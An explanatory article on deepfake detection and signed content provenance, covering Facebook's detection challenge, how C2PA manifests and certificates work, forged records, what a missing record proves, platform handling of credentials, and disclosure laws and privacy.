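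Facebook required the winners to publish their code, which let forgers study it as well as researchers. Schroepfer defended this openness by saying that nine months earlier, nobody could simply download a good detector. He thought that providing a reasonable starting point was probably more important at that stage than worrying about people deliberately trying to fool it. But he told Kahn that Facebook would borrow ideas from the winning program without using the same software on its own site, partly to stop people from working out how to trick it.

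Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that no single approach was best. They suggested that a few trusted organisations share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, while groups that support journalists vet applicants for access to weaker ones. This arrangement could leave people in poorer countries with little help unless someone paid for such groups to operate there.

They also wanted the makers of deepfake tools to build in signatures or watermarks, possibly following the CAI's and Project Origin's standards. They expected these marks to expose fakes made by a school bully or an amateur propagandist with an ordinary app, but not those made by a government with its own engineers. On this view, provenance can be useful, as detection can, even if it doesn't stop the most capable forgers.

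According to Kahn, Schroepfer similarly argued that imperfect detectors could deter less skilled people from posting malicious deepfakes and reduce the work of human moderators. Deterrence is plausible if people expect the platform to catch them. A detector is more likely to save work if it checks only videos that users have reported, because most of its alarms would be false if it scanned every upload.

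### Fakes without traces

The AMP team (England and colleagues) also expected fakes to become so good that no algorithm could reliably distinguish them from real recordings. A detector that examines only the file would then be unreliable even if it were kept secret and trained on more data. A signed provenance record could still help, because checking a signature does not depend on how realistic the picture looks.

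The best detectors in the challenge did well on the clips that Facebook had made and somewhat better than chance on clips from the internet. Many of the fakes therefore contained something a program could recognise, and the challenge did not show that fakes had become perfect. Leibowicz and colleagues agreed that perfect fakes would end the contest between forgers and this kind of detector, but judged at the end of 2020 that research had not yet produced them.

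By 2024 the forecast had not fully come true. In tests on that year's fakes, the best commercial detectors clearly found differences between real and fake, but they made too many errors for anyone to trust a verdict without other evidence. Those tests do not show whether the forecast holds for newer video generators.

People could sometimes expose a fake even if it left no traces in its pixels or sound. Leibowicz and colleagues' examples included finding the original footage, comparing the fake with another recording of the same event, and establishing that a politician was abroad at the time. Aythora and colleagues expected provenance to work alongside other measures, and wrote that Project Origin would not solve disinformation by itself.

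## How signed records of origin work and where they fail

C2PA's standard sets out how to attach a signed record of origin to a picture, video or sound recording. The record, called a manifest and known publicly as Content Credentials, lists statements about where the file came from and how people changed it. Each manifest contains a hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a program can detect a change by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the one in the manifest.

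### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose Lena photographs a flood for a newspaper, using a camera that supports the standard. The camera computes the picture's hash and writes a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions. Every manifest needs at least two (C2PA, 2025). One lists what happened to the file (here, that a camera created it), and the other contains the hash. Lena's camera might also record the time, the place and its own model. It then gathers the assertions into a claim, which it signs.

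The camera signs the claim by combining it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but forging one without the private key is impractical. A certificate authority, an organisation that vets signers, issues a certificate linking the public key to its owner. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached the right site.

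At the newspaper, Omar crops the picture. The cropped file has a different hash, so the camera's manifest no longer matches it. C2PA's guidance requires a manifest to state whether its file was new or opened from an earlier one. Omar's software therefore checks Lena's original and adds a second manifest, which contains the new hash, a note of the crop, the result of the check and a pointer to the first manifest. The software signs this manifest with its own key.

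A reader's software computes the hash of the cropped picture and compares it with the one in the second manifest. It checks the signature, then looks for the signer's certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted authorities. It can also check the signature on Lena's manifest, but it cannot check the hash in that manifest without the uncropped picture. The reader therefore has to rely on Omar's software to have checked the original and described the edit correctly.

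Without a time stamp, a photograph's signed record becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A time-stamping service can prevent this by certifying that the signed file existed while the certificate was still valid. A camera without an internet connection cannot get a time stamp when it takes the picture, so the standard lets someone add one later, before the certificate expires.

The reader's software can return four results:

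| Result | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, trusted signer | The file has not changed since a recognised signer signed it | Whether the signer's statements are true |
| Valid, unknown signer | The file has not changed since somebody signed it | Who signed it, since anyone can make a certificate in any name |
| Altered | The file or its record changed after signing | Who changed it, and whether they only compressed it |
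| No record | Nothing about origin | Whether the file ever had a record |

docs.rs' *Enum ValidationState*, the documentation for one checking program, calls the first three "trusted", "valid" and "invalid".

Even the best result does not prove that the scene was real. Lena could have staged the flood or written a false caption before signing. In March 2024 the BBC attached Content Credentials to a news video about gang violence in Haiti, and later issued a correction because its gunfire audio was misleading. A valid record could show viewers that the video came from the BBC, but they still had to judge whether the BBC had checked it properly. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, likewise bases trust on the signer's identity, and does not include judging whether the signed statements are good or bad.

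Some critics think even the guarantee about changes is too weak. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the hash may leave out parts of the file, which the standard calls exclusion ranges. A manifest inside a file cannot contain a hash of itself, so some exclusion is unavoidable. But the critics want checking software to detect a change to any part of the file, including metadata that C2PA did not create. They also accuse some of C2PA's supporters of overstating what the standard can do, though C2PA itself says it is not a cure-all for misinformation.

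### What C2PA took from AMP

Microsoft's AMP, one of C2PA's forerunners, already had signed manifests, certificates and pointers to earlier versions. England and colleagues designed it mainly for publishers and the companies that distribute their videos. AMP used one hash for a photograph, but divided a video into chunks, typically a few seconds long, and hashed each one. A viewer's software could then check a video as it played, even if the viewer skipped ahead.

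The AMP team expected many websites to discard manifests, so they kept copies in a database. A browser could hash a chunk of video and use the hash to look up the matching manifest. In a demonstration on YouTube, a browser extension showed a green tick when it found one. But if a website compresses the video again, the hashes change and the lookup fails unless someone has registered the new version too.

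AMP addressed this problem with a watermark, a faint pattern hidden in the picture or sound. It contained an identifier and the address of the publisher's service, so software could find the original and compare it with the copy. England and colleagues tuned the watermark to survive ordinary compression but not heavy editing, such as the insertion of a fake face.

AMP also had a public ledger that a group of media organisations would run together. It stored the hash of each manifest with the publisher's signature, and nobody could remove an entry without being noticed. The team expected up to a billion entries a day, or about 11,600 a second, and their prototype handled at least 30,000 a second. The ledger could prove that a publisher had registered a manifest, but it could not stop someone from registering another publisher's work or falsely describing one video as a copy of another.

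C2PA kept some of these parts and made others optional:

| Part of AMP | In the C2PA standard |
|---|---|
| Signed manifests that point to earlier ones | Kept, and extended to cameras, editing software and AI generators |
| Hashes of video chunks | Kept as one of several ways to hash a file |
| Manifests stored apart from the file at first | Usually inside the file, though separate storage is allowed |
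| A shared lookup database | Optional, and any organisation may run one |
| A public ledger | Not required; time-stamping services date the records |
| A watermark that leads back to the manifest | Optional, with a choice of watermarking methods |

C2PA arranges assertions inside a signed claim the way the CAI's 2020 white paper does. It also allows lookup by fingerprint, a code computed from the content that stays nearly the same after small changes. Because two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

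In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, Young, Vaughan and colleagues conclude that a signed manifest and a watermark work best together. A manifest is easy to lose, but if a website removes it, the watermark, which holds little information itself, can lead back to a stored copy. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), detection remains useful alongside such records, and a conflict between the media and its signed history gives an investigator a concrete reason to look closer.

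### Who may sign, and forged records

The current version of the standard, 2.5, was released on October 9, 2026. Anyone can write software that follows it, but a signature counts as trusted only if its certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. C2PA introduced an official list with version 2.0 in January 2024. It opened a certification scheme, the Conformance Program, to the public in October 2025.

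Certificate authorities and companies that make signing or checking products must sign a legal agreement with C2PA and provide evidence that they meet its rules. C2PA then publishes the names of the products that pass. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026) presents this as a way to earn confidence through behaviour that others can verify. A signing product also receives a security level, based partly on how well it protects its private key, and the certificate records that level. A checking program could use the level to treat a picture from a well-protected phone differently from one signed by ordinary software.

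Certification reduces the risk of forged records but does not remove it. In August 2026, the security researcher David Buchanan got Android phones to certify pictures that their cameras had not taken. Google acknowledged the problem but declined to fix it, calling a fix infeasible. A year earlier, Nikon had suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a flaw in the Z6III camera allowed a partly inauthentic picture to carry a valid signature.

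When somebody discovers a forgery, revoking the certificate behind it limits further damage because checking software then rejects that certificate. Revocation can also cast doubt on genuine pictures that relied on the same certificate. Young and colleagues think that conventional cameras without an internet connection cannot produce high-confidence records, and that manufacturers need to build protected processors into them.

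Forgers can also exploit the labels that viewers see to make authentic media appear synthetic or synthetic media appear authentic, which Young and colleagues call "reversal" attacks. For example, if someone used AI to change a tiny part of a genuine photograph, a website might label it as AI-edited and viewers might dismiss the whole image. Their report recommends showing where in the picture the edits are.

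### What a missing record proves

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". How nearly silent depends on how many genuine photographs carry records. Suppose that no fake has a valid record, and that a share c of genuine photographs do. A fake is then certain to lack one, while a genuine photograph lacks one with probability 1 − c. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of new evidence:

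odds of fakery without a record = odds before checking × 1 / (1 − c)

If 5% of genuine photographs carry signed records, a missing record multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. That would raise a 50% chance of being fake to about 51%. If 95% carry records, the multiplier is 1/0.05, or 20, and the same 50% chance would rise to about 95%.

The base rate matters as much for signed records as it does for detectors. If one photograph in 1,000 is fake and 95% of genuine ones carry records, a website that removed every photograph without a record would remove about 50 genuine ones for each fake.

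For this calculation, a record counts only if it reaches the viewer. If cameras signed 95% of genuine photographs but websites deleted 90% of the records, coverage would be 9.5% and the multiplier would be about 1.1. Anyone can also delete the record from a genuine picture and then call the picture fake.

Forged records that pass as valid would make any valid record weaker evidence that a photograph is genuine, especially while few genuine photographs carry one. If 1% of fakes and 5% of genuine photographs carried valid camera records, finding a record would cut the odds of fakery to a fifth of their original value. If 95% of genuine photographs carried records and the rate among fakes stayed at 1%, finding one would cut the odds to about a hundredth of their original value.

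Coverage also differs among groups of photographers. It might be nearly complete at a large news agency and zero among villagers with old phones. A missing record is therefore a reason to doubt a picture attributed to the agency, but no reason to doubt a villager's. WITNESS has long warned that viewers may disbelieve those who lack the right device. Young and colleagues also see a risk that people will discredit authentic media because it has no record.

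### Phones and cameras in late 2026

Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023. Sony and Canon have since added them to some professional models. Google's Pixel 8 and later phones can also sign photographs, as can some phones from the Chinese company Vivo. Both companies' camera apps have passed C2PA's certification, but no dedicated camera had done so by mid-2026. A dedicated camera's signature may be valid within its manufacturer's own system, but a checking program that accepts only signers on C2PA's list may report the signer as unknown.

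Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution, a service for photographers, covered only still images as of December 2026. Besides signing the picture, it can check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat screen. This check is useful because a camera can put a valid signature on a photograph of a fake picture.

Sony sells video cameras that sign footage. In 2025, its PXW-Z300 became the first camcorder to support C2PA, according to *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* (小寺, 2026), a Japanese report on a meeting of broadcasters in Tokyo. Adobe Premiere supported the standard, but specialist news-editing programs did not. A broadcaster that edits signed footage in one of those programs can lose the record of its origin before the footage reaches viewers.

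Apple built its own system, Apple Reference Image, for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) argues that systems based on C2PA sign a picture too late, after software has processed it, and that a viewer cannot detect a failure in the later chain of edits. In Apple's design, the sensor signs the pixels as soon as it captures them. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable picture, which the company says no one at Apple can see.

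The phone also collects a signed time stamp about every 15 minutes and another after taking the picture, so the two stamps mark the earliest and latest times the photographer could have taken it. If someone creates a fraudulent image, Apple can revoke it without revealing the photographer's identity.

Photographers must turn Apple Reference Image on, and iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reported limits on its launch in China and the European Union. Developers also questioned what the system proves, asking whether someone could photograph a screen, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Signing at the sensor protects against later changes to the data, but the sensor still records whatever is in front of it.

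### What social platforms do with records

In October 2025 The Washington Post tested whether a record would survive on social media. Its reporters made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora and confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, including the words "Created using Generative AI". They posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. As the newspaper reported in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, every platform removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description that viewers had to open.

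That test used only one video, but later, larger tests also found gaps. In 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, uploaded material from several companies' AI models to social media platforms. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But across all the models, YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram 14%.

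In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cited those rates and ran their own test with ten AI tools. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin. The platforms may have improved since 2025, but the three tests used different material and different sets of platforms, so their figures do not establish a trend.

The researchers also collected public posts on subjects such as elections and health, and had experts examine 500 of them. The platform had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The labeling rate was lower than in the upload test, as expected if many of the deepfakes reached the platform without a signal it could read.

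A platform can read a record, add its own label and then delete the record. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that deletion was still common. After deletion, viewers have to trust the platform's label because they cannot check the signature. For a news photograph like Lena's, deletion also removes the name of the newspaper and the history of edits. Platforms often resize or compress uploads, which would break the match with the hash even if they kept the record. To keep a valid record, a platform would have to add its own manifest, as Omar's software did, or use a watermark to find the original manifest.

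Even a correct label can mislead people. Arosha Bandara of the Open University told The Washington Post that research with Dilrukshi Gamage had found labels effective at informing people that content was fake. But Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims that came with AI-generated material, and more likely to believe misleading AI material that had no label. The second effect is a particular problem while platforms miss so many deepfakes, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real.

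### Disclosure laws and privacy

The EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks on their output since August 2, 2026, with a four-month grace period for systems already on the market. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose it, unless they act in a purely personal capacity, which may exempt many social media users. The EU's Digital Services Act lists labels among the measures large platforms can take against serious risks, but doesn't directly require them. A California law passed in October 2025 requires large platforms to show users any information attached to a file that indicates AI generation or alteration. The law as signed sets January 1, 2027 as the starting date for platforms, though The Washington Post gave it as 2026.

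WITNESS generally supports such rules but warns that badly designed records could help people identify and track the author of a file. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from one of its reports in which a documentary filmmaker wants to anonymously give journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing. Her foreign distributors require software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software puts those details in the record, or a company can connect the record to her account, the footage could reveal her identity even though she never used AI.

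The standard does not require a manifest to include the photographer's name. But a certificate that belongs to one device could still link several anonymous pictures, and a single picture with a known author would then reveal who took the rest. Deleting the record protects the source but also removes the evidence that would have helped journalists trust the footage.

Apple cites this risk as another reason for its own system, which it designed so that outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. But according to InfoQ, developers on Hacker News and Reddit objected that this anonymity depends on Apple's servers.
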